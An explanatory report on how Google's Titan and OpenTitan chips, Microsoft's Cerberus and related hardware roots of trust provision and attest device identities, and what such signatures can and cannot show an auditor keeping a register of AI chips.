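# Cloud companies' own hardware roots of trust as identities for AI chips: Google Titan, Microsoft Cerberus and AWS Nitro

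## What a signed chip identity is and why cloud companies made their own

A signed chip identity is a secret cryptographic key inside a piece of hardware, together with a certificate in which some organisation vouches for that key. Data centres use these identities to decide which machines may join a network or receive customers' data. Chipmakers issue them for the processors they design and sell. Some operators, the cloud companies that own and run the servers, also issue them for their own hardware. Google does this with a security chip called Titan, Microsoft with Cerberus and Amazon with Nitro.

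A register of AI chips supports oversight by recording individual chips, their holders and their locations. Suppose an operator tells the register's keeper that a server holds eight accelerators (GPUs, TPUs or other processors built for AI work) and offers the server's signed identity as evidence. Even if the identity is genuine, the keeper must work out which object it belongs to and whether it is evidence about the accelerators. If the chipmaker has also issued certificates for the accelerators, the keeper must decide whether those certificates and the signed identity describe the same hardware.

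### One challenge, from random number to root

A signed chip identity starts with a key pair, two mathematically related numbers. The private key produces signatures, and anyone can use the public key to check them. Nobody can feasibly derive the private key from the public key. When hardware holds the private key and never releases it, a valid signature is evidence that this particular piece of hardware took part in the exchange.

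An attestation is a signed report of a device's identity and the software it started. To request one, a verifier, such as an auditor's computer, sends the device a fresh random number, called a nonce. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on running AI workloads confidentially across CPUs and GPUs, describes how an NVIDIA Hopper GPU replies. The GPU includes the nonce in a report about itself and signs the report with a private attestation key. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and checks that the nonce is the one it sent. An old reply fails the second check because it contains a different nonce.

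The nonce fixes the date only loosely. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2023 architecture for attestation, notes that the signature must be newer than the nonce, but the signed values may have been stored since the machine started. An auditor who receives a freshly signed list of components knows roughly when the device signed it, but not when it was compiled.

So far the auditor knows only that something with a certain private key has answered. A certificate identifies the key's owner. It is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular thing. The authority's own key also needs a certificate, so certificates form a chain, which ends at a root certificate that the verifier has to trust for reasons other than cryptography. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced this chain for an NVIDIA H100,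 a GPU of the Hopper generation, and found five certificates. Two come from the GPU. The other three, including the root, come from NVIDIA's driver software on the machine under examination, so the verifier replaces that copy of the root with its own. It also asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, meaning that nobody should accept them any longer. An auditor who takes the root certificate from the company under audit loses the protection of having an independent copy.

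Certificates are public, and anyone can copy one. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), a specification from a consortium that shares designs for data-centre hardware, describes a hostile device that presents an honest device's certificate chain. The hostile device fails the challenge because it lacks the matching private key, but it would succeed if there were no challenge. A spreadsheet of certificates that an operator exports from its own database is therefore just a list of keys that some authority once signed, and very weak evidence that the operator has the devices today.

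The report also contains measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of firmware, software or settings, which the device records before they take effect. Where a device accumulates several in one place, it applies the rule

new value = Hash(old value ‖ new input)

so that nobody can drop or reorder an entry without changing the result. An H100's report has 64 measurement records, and the verifier compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each firmware and driver version. A register keeper may care little about firmware versions, but cannot skip this step: firmware that an attacker has altered might sign a false report, and the measurements are how the verifier finds out.

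Each layer of code measures the next before starting it. The bottom layer has nothing beneath it to measure it, so somebody has to vouch for it. This bottom layer is the root of trust, a small piece of hardware whose keys and first code everything else in the machine relies on.

A chipmaker begins creating a chip's identity in the factory. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the fuses of each H100 and signs a certificate for that key, called a device certificate. Each time the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, then signs that key's certificate with the identity key. If the firmware changes, the GPU derives a different attestation key but keeps the same permanent identity. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines a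 standard for this general pattern, DICE, in which a device combines its own secret with a hash of the first code it runs and derives its later keys from the result.

The Open Compute Project describes a device identity key as a "trustworthy serial number". That seems fair as long as nobody kept a copy of the private key. Some manufacturers generate keys outside the chip and inject them, because this is faster in production. The specification recommends that the device generate its own key, and requires the manufacturer to declare which method it used. An auditor can ask for that declaration.

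Even a flawless device certificate doesn't show who owns the device. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The maker's signature can't distinguish between the two. They add that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so owners often want to run their own authority that vouches only for equipment they own. The large cloud companies had reached a similar conclusion several years earlier.

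### Why the operators built their own

Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) dates the earliest Titan designs to 2014. The public heard of a custom security chip in January 2017, when SiliconANGLE (2017) reported on a Google paper about the company's infrastructure. Microsoft announced Cerberus later that year.

Cloud companies made their own chip identities partly because of how they buy hardware. Google Cloud says Google designs its own server boards but fills them with parts from outside vendors that it vets. A cloud server has processors, network adapters, storage drives and management controllers from several suppliers, each with its own firmware. The Open Compute Project, whose contributors included engineers from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Intel, held that servers had no standard, open and automatic way to establish trust in such parts until the first version of its specification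 in November 2020. An operator could not easily check whether a network adapter still ran the firmware its manufacturer had installed. Google Cloud says it used its own design to certify the original Titan chips because it made them before the relevant standards existed.

Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), standard security chips that hold keys and record measurements, were already on the market. But Google Cloud lists things that Titan does and ordinary TPMs generally do not, such as attesting to its own internal firmware. It also notes that an attacker with physical access can defeat some TPM installations by inserting a device on the wires between the TPM and the processor. Google apparently needed a chip that it could verify at every level and fit to every kind of board, not just one that held a key.

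Cloud companies also worried about firmware, which runs before the operating system and is mostly hidden from it. Data Center Knowledge wrote that governments had been exploiting firmware flaws in ways that could survive a reinstallation of the operating system, which is a serious risk for a company that rents the same machine to one customer after another. Microsoft said Cerberus should help protect against insiders with administrative rights or access to the hardware, malware that exploits bugs in the software above the firmware, tampering during manufacture or transit, and compromised firmware files. In *Titan in depth*, Savagaonkar and Porter (2017) gave similar reasons for Google's chip and added that the company designed its logic in-house to reduce the chance of a hardware backdoor.

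Google also needed a way to identify its own machines. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2018, the Google engineer Scott Johnson asked, "how do we even know it is our equipment?" Reporting on the talk in *Google's Titan*, McLellan (2018) observed that a company with millions of servers cannot send someone to look, and recalled stories that the US National Security Agency had intercepted shipments of Cisco routers to plant logging devices. Google tagged every device cryptographically to solve this. According to live notes by Cutress (2018), in *Hot Chips 2018*, the solution had to work regardless of vendor, and no outside product had everything Google wanted. In The Next Platform's *Getting To The Root Of Security With Trusted Silicon*, Johnson argues that anyone who wants a trustworthy chain must control all of it.

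Standards have since caught up a good deal, but operators still have reasons to issue their own device certificates. A draft from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, gives two relevant reasons. An operator with devices from many makers can check them all against a single root. And if thieves later steal a chipmaker's signing keys, the operator's certificates for devices already in service remain valid. The draft also notes that an operator still relies on the chipmaker's certificate to confirm that a device is authentic when it issues its own certificate for that device.

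These reasons come from the companies themselves, mostly from product announcements and conference talks. The claim that they had to build their own hardware flatters their engineers, but the dates of the standards do support it. More important for an auditor, every reason concerns an operator protecting itself. Johnson wanted Google to recognise its own machines, and neither he nor Microsoft mentioned an outsider who needs to check whether a particular GPU is in a particular building. A reader commenting on Cutress's notes complained that Google trusts only itself and asked how anyone else was supposed to trust Google.

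### Four questions, and the difference between a board and a GPU

It helps to have a name for what the operators built. An operator anchor is a root of trust that an operator designed or specified and whose identity the operator signs. An operator certificate is any certificate an operator signs for a key inside a device it owns, whoever made the device. Before entering either in a register, an auditor needs four answers:

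1. Which physical object holds the private key?
2. Who signed for that key?
3. Who outside the company can check the signature?
4. What happens to the identity when the object moves?

An H100 holds its own key, and NVIDIA signed the device certificate for that key. An outsider who trusts NVIDIA's root can check the GPU's report, though somebody with access to the machine has to send the nonce to the GPU and return the report. The key moves with the GPU, and the certificate stays valid wherever the GPU is. A register that relies on this certificate alone can therefore list the wrong location for a chip for years without any signature failing.

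The signing key in a cloud company's own root of trust may not be in the AI chip itself. Titan, for example, is a separate chip. Google Cloud explains that it sits on the wiring between a processor and the flash memory that holds the processor's boot firmware, and checks that firmware before letting the processor start. The processor may be a server's CPU, the small controller that manages the server remotely, or a machine learning accelerator. In each case, the signing key is in Titan, not in the processor. The first draft of Cerberus that Microsoft contributed covered motherboard firmware and left GPUs and other peripherals to later extensions.

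Gu and colleagues ran their tests on a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s. If a similar server had an operator anchor on its motherboard, a technician could remove and sell two of the GPUs and the server would still pass an auditor's check, because no GPU takes part in it. The anchor would sign the auditor's nonce, the certificates would lead to the operator's root, and the measurements of the motherboard firmware would match the expected values. The threat model in the same paper includes an adversary who detaches GPUs, reattaches them or removes them from the machine.

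An operator's anchor can sign an inventory of the GPUs on the board, but an auditor then needs to know where the inventory came from. In the Open Compute Project's design, the platform challenges each device in turn and assembles the inventory from their separate answers, rather than having one device vouch for another attached to it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for machines with many parts, in which a lead device gathers signed evidence from the others and adds evidence about the layout of the whole. An auditor can check each GPU's signed answer if it comes with the inventory. If the inventory holds only serial numbers, the signature shows only that the anchor signed the list, and the list's accuracy depends on the software that filled it in.

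Chipmakers' certificates can mislead in the same way, because you can't tell from the maker's name whether the key is in the silicon that does the computing or in a helper chip next to it. Gu and colleagues found that some H100 systems have an external security controller, made by Microchip, that checks the firmware of the GPU's own security processor. In the switch system of its GB200 generation, NVIDIA keeps attestation keys in an external root of trust, an internal one or a TPM, depending on the component, and all the keys chain to an NVIDIA authority. Google separates the identity of the chip from that of the hardware around it. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* says that a block called Caliptra provides a unique identity within each silicon package, while Titan identifies machines, cards and peripherals.

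A register that counted every certificate as a chip would list at least nine AI chips for the eight-GPU server above, eight from NVIDIA's certificates and one from the operator's. If it used only the operator's certificate, it would list one chip, or eight based solely on the operator's claim. It is safer to record each key under the object that holds it, with separate rows for the board and each GPU, and to require separate evidence that a particular GPU is on a particular board.

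## Google Titan: how each chip gets its identity and what the identity proves

A Titan chip creates its private key at the plant that packages and tests it, before it is mounted on a board and built into a server or network device. Google Cloud's description of the chip, last updated in January 2025, gives the fullest public account of this step.

### In the unattended room

Google gives Titan chips their identities at an outside contractor's plant and has tried to keep people out of the process. New chips enter a secure room through an enclosure in one wall. Cameras cover all four corners, nobody is inside while the chips receive their identities, and the door should open only in an operational emergency. An automated handler presses each chip onto a "bed of nails", a set of electrical contacts, and the chip powers on.

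Each handler contains another Titan chip, which Google calls a Scribe. Epoxy with unique tamper-evident markings covers the Scribe. It releases the new chip from reset and feeds it a provisioning program, and then:

1. The new chip checks the program's signature with a public key in its mask ROM, memory whose contents nobody can change after fabrication.
2. The program takes a random value from the chip's own hardware random number generator and burns it into the chip's fuses. This value is the internal device secret, from which the chip derives all its later keys.
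3. The chip derives a public key from the secret and puts it in a "personalization manifest". A class key, built into the chip's logic design, authenticates the manifest.
4. The Scribe reads the manifest and signs it with a key of its own, and the signed manifest goes to a Google registry database.

The Scribe never learns the device secret. Someone who recorded everything the new chip sent to the Scribe would have a public key and some signatures, but could not use them to impersonate the chip.

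The class key and the Scribe's signature guard against different frauds. The class key is part of the design, so presumably every Titan of that design has it. It therefore shows only what kind of chip produced the manifest, while the Scribe's signature shows that the chip went through this room. If the contractor secretly made extra Titans, they might work, but Google's registry would have no entry for them.

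A thief would therefore want the Scribe's signing key. Google registers each Scribe's key in an in-person ceremony, where a quorum (at least k of n authorised people) sets up an encrypted copy that only that Scribe can decrypt. The Scribe fetches this copy from a Google service each time it starts. It keeps the decrypted key in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so a Scribe that is unplugged and carried out of the plant no longer holds its signing key.

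These measures protect well against the contractor and a few dishonest Google employees. They do not constrain Google as a whole, which wrote the provisioning program, runs the registry and controls the Scribes' keys. If Google registered a public key whose private half was in an ordinary file, an outsider could not tell from the registry entry. Google has no reason to deceive itself this way, but a register keeper auditing Google has to consider the possibility. Similarly, the public evidence that each chip generates its own secret, as the Open Compute Project recommends, is Google's own description.

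### The 2017 account and the current one

Savagaonkar and Porter wrote in August 2017 that the manufacturing process stored each chip's "unique keying material" in the registry database, along with information about where the chip came from. Read literally, that could mean Google kept a copy of the secret. According to the more precise January 2025 account, the registry gets a manifest with the public key.

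In the 2017 design, an offline Titan Certification Authority held the keys that protected the registry database. To get an identity certificate, a Titan chip produced a certificate signing request, a message containing the public key to be certified. A quorum of administrators directed the authority, which checked the request against the database before signing the certificate.

Google Cloud's current documents do not mention a Titan Certification Authority. In the January 2025 account, Google's back-end systems compare a chip's public key directly with the manifests in the registry. Google Cloud's separate document on boot integrity, last updated in May 2024, describes an internal certificate authority that signs certificates for machines and issues new ones whenever Google updates their software. This is probably a separate system, because the Titan authority is offline and has to gather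 its administrators, which would make such frequent signing awkward. Google Cloud's overview of the wider Titanium architecture, last updated in September 2024, says that the root keys for most of Google's services are kept either offline, in hardware security modules and safes, or in live systems that need a quorum of data stores. It does not specify which applies to Titan.

Google may well still use an offline quorum to sign Titan certificates, but an auditor would need Google to confirm that rather than cite the 2017 post as evidence of current practice.

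### From power-on to the first instruction

In a finished server, Titan's place between the processor and its boot flash lets it read every byte of the boot firmware before the processor does. When the power comes on, Google Cloud gives this order of events:

1. Titan holds the server's processor in reset, so that it cannot run anything, while Titan's own small processor runs code from read-only memory.
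2. Titan tests all its memory for tampering, including the read-only part.
3. The read-only code verifies the signature on Titan's firmware, mixes the firmware's identity into Titan's key hierarchy and loads the firmware.
4. Titan's firmware verifies the signature on the server processor's boot firmware. The processor cannot read the flash until this check succeeds.
5. Titan releases the processor from reset.
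6. The processor runs the verified firmware. It may load further boot images, measure them and send the measurements to Titan.

Google calls the result first-instruction integrity. Google can identify the boot firmware and operating system that a machine started, beginning with the first instruction. On processors that accept microcode updates (patches to the processor's own internal instructions), Google also knows which patches the processor fetched before that instruction. Starting this early matters because malicious code that runs before the checks can interfere with them, as hostile firmware could if checking began only when the operating system loaded.

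Titan's position on the board is also a weakness. It connects to the processor through a fairly slow serial connection (SPI), and Google Cloud acknowledges that an attacker who tampers with this connection can bypass an external root of trust. In principle, such an attacker could let Titan inspect good firmware and then give the processor something else. Google's threat model also includes an attacker who taps the wires to steal a credential after Titan has decrypted it. Newer Titan installations counter this with a root of trust inside the processor package, and in May 2024 Google was still developing a standard method based on Caliptra, a root-of-trust block built into the silicon.

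Google's concern here is a rogue technician. For a register, the more relevant attacker is the operator, which owns the building and can spend as long as it likes physically altering the hardware. It's worth asking which generation of Titan a server has and whether its processor also contains an integrated root of trust.

### A credential that opens only for the right software

Titan's own key identifies the chip. In everyday traffic, Google's machines identify each other with a separate machine credential, which consists of a key pair and a certificate from Google's internal authority. Each machine checks the other's certificate before they exchange data.

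Google stores this credential on the machine's disk in sealed form. Sealing means encrypting data so that Titan will decrypt it only if the machine has met a stated condition. Google Cloud explains the process with a server that has to move from a vulnerable kernel, version A, to a repaired version B. (The kernel is the core of the operating system.)

Google's automation system starts the update and tells the credential system which software the machine should run. The credential system requests a sealing key from Titan, which will use the key only if the machine boots that software. It then checks whether the key's condition matches the automation system's instructions. If so, the credential system issues a new credential, encrypts it with the sealing key and stores it on the disk.

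The next time the server starts, Titan measures the boot firmware, the firmware measures the kernel, and the kernel measures the programs that run on it. If every measurement meets the condition, the operating system gets the credential. If version A has started instead, the credential remains encrypted, and the server cannot join its cluster or receive work until an automated process repairs it. Google also revokes the old credential, which version A could still decrypt.

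Google Cloud calls this "implicit attestation". A machine can use its credential only if it started the right software, so nobody has to inspect a list of hashes. This is efficient for a very large fleet, but it gives an outsider little to examine. If an auditor persuaded Google to have a server sign a nonce with its machine credential, the auditor would see a valid signature and a certificate from Google, but would have to rely on Google's account of the condition under which Google sealed the key.

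The machine credential is also a poor permanent identifier for a server. Google replaces it as software changes, so a register that identified servers by these certificates would count a server as new after a kernel update. A copy of the encrypted credential is useless on another server, because it can be decrypted only with the Titan chip that made the sealing key. But while the server is running, its operating system has access to the decrypted private key, whereas Titan's device secret stays in the chip. For a lasting record, an auditor should ask for the Titan chip's own public key.

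### Shutting out old Titan firmware

Titan's firmware can have bugs too. If an attacker reinstalls an old, vulnerable version, it will still pass the signature check because Google signed it.

Google deals with this by tying keys to version numbers. When Titan starts, its bootloader reads the version number from the signed firmware and passes it to the hardware that derives keys. Firmware of version X can obtain the chip's keys for every version up to and including X, and none for any later version. Google Cloud does not publish the function it uses, but a chain of hashes would have the required property:

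K(v − 1) = Hash(K(v))

K(v) is the key for version v. Whoever has K(8) can hash it to get K(7), hash that to get K(6), and so on. Nobody can feasibly reverse the hash, so K(7) is no help in finding K(8).

Suppose version 7 has a serious flaw and Google releases version 8. Google then issues each machine a new credential, encrypted with that chip's version-8 key. Patched chips can decrypt it and can still read data from version 7. A chip that an attacker has rolled back to version 7 can't decrypt the new credential, but it could still decrypt the old one, so Google must also stop accepting the old credential.

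When Titan signs something with its device-unique key, the endorsement includes the firmware version, so a chip with old firmware cannot appear to be an updated one. Google signs the firmware itself with a key in an offline hardware security module, again under quorum control. For a register keeper, a Titan signature should therefore come with a version number, and a signature from a version with a known flaw deserves much less weight even if it is mathematically valid.

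### What to enter in a register

Each Titan key belongs in a row for the Titan chip and the board or card that carries it. One machine may have several such chips, so the number of Titan keys at a site is not the number of servers. Google Cloud describes Titan chips that help protect individual cards and peripherals. It also describes motherboards on which separate wires connect every root of trust to a main one that stores backup firmware. Where a Titan chip guards an accelerator's boot firmware, its signature is evidence that the chip started something with that firmware.

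Every signature on the identity traces back to Google. A Scribe signs for the chip, and Google's internal authority signs for the machine. Neither Google Cloud nor Savagaonkar and Porter mention an outside organisation that countersigns the manifests or holds a copy of the registry.

A Titan chip keeps its device secret when its board is moved, and nothing in the start-up sequence establishes which building it is in. Google can respond to a move by refusing the machine a new credential. Google Cloud says that unique keys let Google trust only the chips it expects to be running in its data centres. But those expectations are in Google's records, and a chip that Google has sold or lost could go on producing valid signatures for anyone who still accepted its public key. In September 2024 Google was adding regional information to more of its internal identity systems. That could make a credential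 more useful as evidence of location, although the region would be Google's statement about the machine, not a measurement by Titan.

The motherboard's Titan identity does not change when a technician removes an accelerator. Google compares a server's hardware with the intended hardware before admitting the server to production, and evidence about a particular accelerator would have to come from that comparison.

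### Who outside Google can check

Google does not appear to offer any public way to send a nonce to a Titan chip, look up its manifest or obtain the certificates that authenticate it. Several outsiders still depend on Titan, and they differ a good deal in what they can see.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs large Gemini models on users' private data, using servers with TPUs, Google's own AI accelerators. Titan anchors the servers' attestation, which Google describes as "internal-facing". Google's own systems check it with factory-provisioned keys bound to Titan. Servers that pass can use a separate secret key. A Pixel phone never receives anything signed by Titan, and it will talk only to servers that can prove they control that separate key.

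Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the service, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) explains in more detail how the phone comes to trust a server. The phone's software contains a public key. A Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, the central system that assigns work to Google's machines. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The phone therefore relies on Keystore to check the token and Borg Prime to check the attestation.

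Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design protects strongly against a malicious insider, but that Google could defeat it if the whole organisation decided to, for instance by having Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens. They were writing about user data and considered this unavoidable when one company builds the hardware. The weakness is more serious for a register, because its keeper has to guard against the operator acting as a whole. Anderson and colleagues also found that only Google, and auditors it grants internal access, can verify whether anyone has compromised the system's components.

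Google said in November 2025 that future releases would let outside experts inspect attestation evidence. The aim is to confirm that the servers run only approved software, so these inspections may not reveal the identities of individual chips.

In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that part of its private AI service would run in Google's data centres, on machines with Titan chips, Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe Titan as protecting the boot process and the hardware platform. Intel's and NVIDIA's security features protect data while the machines process it.

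Two of Apple's precautions would suit a register well. Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger of all the Google hardware that the service uses, so Google could not quietly remove a machine from it. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple also requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors, so a false statement by one vendor would not be enough to pass the check.

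It isn't clear how much of this depends on Titan's identity, because Apple didn't say in the announcement whether it verifies Titan's signatures itself or accepts a result from Google, or which pairs of vendors vouch for which parts. It promised a fuller technical guide later in 2026 and said the complete set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. The arrangement covers only machines that serve Apple, and Apple had the bargaining power to ask for it.

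Ordinary Google Cloud customers can get signed evidence about the confidential virtual machines they rent, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the server, but not about Titan. Google Cloud Attestation issues tokens about these virtual machines, which customers can check with a public key or a root certificate that they download. An auditor could easily mistake that root for Titan's, but the underlying evidence comes from the chipmakers' hardware, mainly AMD's and Intel's processors and NVIDIA's GPUs. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) reports that users of one such product, Confidential Space, can now have Intel, instead of Google, check the evidence. It does not announce anything comparable for Titan.

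A customer's assurance about a Google accelerator can start with another company's chip. In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, a TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing for cloud customers. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the system uses AMD host processors, whose security features check each TPU's identity and configuration before giving it access to protected memory. Some customers will be able to install the system in their own data centres, where a check that only Google's internal systems can carry out would be of limited use. Important security details of the 8tx remain unpublished.

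An auditor who wants evidence from Titan will therefore have to negotiate for it. A useful minimum would be the chip's signed manifest, the public key of the Scribe that signed it, and a fresh signature over the auditor's own nonce. These would show that a key Google had enrolled was in use that day. Titan's audit logs could also help. Savagaonkar and Porter explain that Titan signs log messages together with successive values of a counter that only goes up, so even an insider with full control of the machine can't remove an entry unnoticed. An outsider would again need the chip's public key to check the signatures. Google's public host registry serves a different purpose, which is to help outsiders establish whether a machine is in a Google data centre.

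### OpenTitan in Google's data centres

Since 2019 Google has also been developing an open-source root of trust, OpenTitan, with the non-profit company lowRISC and other partners. Anyone can read OpenTitan's design, whereas Google designed Titan's logic in-house. Production began in February 2025, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), and the chipmaker Nuvoton makes the first chip.

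OpenTitan is not yet confirmed to be in service in Google's data centres. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced on 4 March that the chip was shipping in Chromebooks, and that work to deploy it in data centres was "underway and expected to land later this year". lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks* (2026) repeats that forecast, and OpenTitan's own timeline lists the Chromebooks as its first production deployment. However, lowRISC's home page was already advertising the design that March as in production for Google's data centres, which went beyond Google's statement. As of early December 2026, Google does not seem to have announced that the deployment is complete.

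Google's own documents can add to the confusion between Titan and OpenTitan. Google Cloud's Titanium overview of September 2024 lists OpenTitan as an open-source project that Google uses in connection with Titan chips. Production of OpenTitan silicon didn't begin until months later, so Google's servers can't have been using production OpenTitan chips at the time. An auditor should ask exactly which part is in each server.

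If Google installs the new chip, outsiders will be able to study how it generates and protects its keys. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the German institute tested engineering samples and production versions of the chip under a strong attack model before their deployment in servers and Chromebooks, and that its work led to several hardening measures. But outsiders will not be able to learn from the published design which chips Google has enrolled, and Google could keep that registry as private as the present one.

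The first OpenTitan part can check its boot firmware with a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Google plans to support such schemes in attestation only in a second-generation part, which is now in development. A register that relies on signatures from the first part will therefore probably need to replace them before quantum computers can forge them.

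## Microsoft Cerberus: an open specification with a Microsoft-signed identity

The name Cerberus refers both to a public design for a root of trust and to the Cerberus chips in Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and a register should distinguish between them. Microsoft began contributing the design to the Open Compute Project in 2017, and any supplier can build it into a chip. Microsoft says that each Cerberus chip in Azure has a unique cryptographic identity, with a certificate chain that ends at a Microsoft certificate authority.

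A chip can follow the design without having an identity that Microsoft recognises. Microsoft opened the source code and tools to everyone in May 2020, after working on the project with Intel, AMD, Broadcom, Nuvoton, Mellanox and NXP (Vaid, 2020, *Accelerating open source and hardware innovation to meet data and security demands*). The next month OpenTitan started *Manticore* (2020), a separate implementation of the Cerberus protocol, though its developers last updated the code in April 2022. A chip running such code could answer a Cerberus challenge, but its certificates would lead to whichever authority its owner had chosen. If a supplier describes a server as Cerberus-compliant, an auditor still has to check the root certificate to find out whether the identity is Azure's.

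Because the Cerberus design is open, outsiders can read what a signed reply is supposed to cover, which is one advantage over Titan. The design reveals less about how the Azure chips get their keys. Microsoft says that nobody can clone a Cerberus identity, but its description of Cerberus in Azure includes nothing like Google's account of the unattended room.

### How the platform questions its components

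Cerberus arranges roots of trust in a two-level hierarchy, which the Open Compute Project's *OCP Security Announces version 1.0 specs for Root of Trust* (2020) describes. A platform root of trust checks the server's firmware, then requires every peripheral to show what it is running. A component root of trust sits on each peripheral, such as a network card or a drive, and checks that peripheral's firmware. In Microsoft's original design, the platform root of trust is a separate microcontroller between the processor and its boot flash, where Titan also sits.

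Two Microsoft engineers, Weimer and Hamdy (2021), in *Project Cerberus*, set out the exchange between the two levels:

1. The platform sends a "Get Digests" request. The component replies with a hash of every certificate in its chain.
2. The platform sends "Get Certificate" once for each certificate. The last one belongs to the key that will sign the component's replies.
3. The platform checks that it trusts the root certificate, then checks each signature in the chain. If either check fails, it stops and treats the component as untrusted.
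4. The platform sends a "Challenge" containing a nonce.
5. The component signs a reply that includes its main measurement, and the platform checks the signature and compares the measurement with the values it allows.

A component can hold up to eight certificate chains but needs only one. Checking the hashes first saves time, because a platform that remembers them from last time can skip downloading certificates that haven't changed. The platform can also detect a swapped component, since a different device has a different certificate. But under the specification, changed hashes only prompt the platform to fetch and check the new chain, and the exchange continues if the new device is acceptable.

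An auditor also needs to know what the signed measurement covers. A Cerberus device has up to five measurement registers, numbered 0 to 4, which accumulate hashes by the rule given earlier. A Challenge returns only register 0. Weimer and Hamdy recommend that, in a platform root of trust, register 0 contain only measurements of the root of trust's own firmware. The results of checking the components go into registers 1 and 2, which take a separate request. An auditor who sends a Challenge to a server's Cerberus chip and gets a correct answer therefore learns nothing about the peripherals.

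Even registers 1 and 2 are only hashes, and the specification leaves their internal arrangement to the device maker. An auditor would learn more by asking for the attestation log, an optional feature that lists each measurement behind a register's final value. The auditor can hash the entries in order and compare the result with the signed register.

Registers 3 and 4 are for the server's processor to write to, much as it would to a TPM. An operator could use one of them to cover a list of GPU serial numbers with a Cerberus signature, though the signature would not prove that the list is accurate.

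### Permitted firmware and permitted parts

Cerberus decides what is acceptable by consulting manifests, which are signed configuration files with version numbers that can only go up. There are three types:

- The platform firmware manifest lists the firmware versions that a processor may load, with the expected hash of each image. After an update, the root of trust also checks that the unused parts of the flash memory are blank, so that nobody can hide code there.
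- The platform configuration data describes the server: which components to question, how to reach them, and what to do if one fails.
- The component firmware manifest lists the measurements that each type of component may report, and the root certificates that its chain may end at.

The operator sets the policy. One setting, "passive", records a component's failure but lets the component start anyway, so a running server isn't proof that its components passed.

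For a register of chips, the main limitation is that Weimer and Hamdy match components to the manifests by type, and a single entry with a count can describe several identical devices. Suppose the manifests covered the eight GPUs in the server from the first section, and a technician replaced one with another of the same model. The replacement would pass because it would have its own key, a valid certificate and permitted firmware. The count might reveal an empty slot, but the manifests don't specify which eight GPUs should be there.

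This makes sense for Microsoft, which wants to keep bad firmware out of its cloud and often has to replace broken parts without rewriting a manifest. A register keeper, by contrast, needs to know when a part has been replaced. During the exchange the platform receives a certificate that identifies the individual component, and an auditor should ask for that certificate and the component's signed reply as well as the platform's verification result.

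The manifest's list of permitted roots determines whose signature a component can carry. If the manifest has no such list for a component, the component's certificate chain must share a root with the platform's. An operator can therefore issue its own certificates for components, or keep a chipmaker's certificates and add the chipmaker's root to the list. In the second case, the component has no competing identity, because the chipmaker vouches for the component while Microsoft vouches for the board.

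Some suppliers do not let the operator choose the root certificate. NVIDIA states in its documentation for data-centre network devices that the devices' external roots of trust carry certificates under an NVIDIA root and do not support anyone else's. A Cerberus platform that checked such a device would have to accept NVIDIA's root.

### Are GPU boards included?

In principle, Cerberus can collect an identity from any component that has its own root of trust and supports the required protocol. In its description of Azure, Microsoft says that Cerberus measurements can validate the host, the management controller and "all peripherals". It gives network cards and systems-on-a-chip as examples but doesn't mention GPUs. GPUs were on the list of future extensions in 2017, but Microsoft does not appear to have published an account of Cerberus checking a GPU board since then.

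"All peripherals" may well include AI chips, but there were practical obstacles, at least for a while. The 2021 draft covered only components that used Cerberus's own protocol. A revision in February 2022 added SPDM, a more widely used standard for the same job, but every component still had to answer one Cerberus request, for its device ID, so that the platform could find it in the configuration data. A GPU that supported only SPDM would not have met that requirement.

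An auditor can find out whether a particular server's Cerberus signature provides evidence about its GPU by asking for the server's configuration data and component manifest. If neither file has an entry for the GPU, the signature provides no evidence about it. If both do, the auditor can see which root certificates Microsoft accepts for that GPU model and whether a failed check would have stopped the GPU from starting.

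GPUs often sit in a separate chassis with its own management controller. Vaid wrote in 2020 that Microsoft and its partners intended to add a module containing a root of trust to shared designs for accelerator systems. Such a module would identify the chassis but not the GPUs inside it.

### Hydra, Caliptra and the Integrated HSM

Microsoft has since announced three more pieces of security hardware. They do different jobs, but an operator could present any of them to an auditor as "hardware identity".

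Hydra is a management controller that Microsoft designed with Nuvoton and announced in October 2022. Azure already used Cerberus to check the management controller's firmware from outside. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, and his colleague Bryan Kelly explained that this was no longer enough once Microsoft wanted to restrict administrators with physical access to the hardware, because the controller also needed a secure link to the external root of trust. Hydra therefore has a root of trust in its own silicon that supports DICE. This root of trust can also block access to a processor's debugging interface until the controller has attested to its state.

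Hydra can therefore carry an identity, which belongs to the management controller. Russinovich and Kelly did not specify who signs it. A server with both Hydra and a separate Cerberus chip could have two valid certificates, although a register would treat it as one machine.

Microsoft developed Caliptra, the root-of-trust block that Google also uses, with AMD, Google and NVIDIA. Caliptra carries an identity too, but Russinovich and Kelly describe it as the device manufacturer's. A GPU with Caliptra would therefore have its manufacturer's identity, even in a server where Microsoft signs the identity of every other component.

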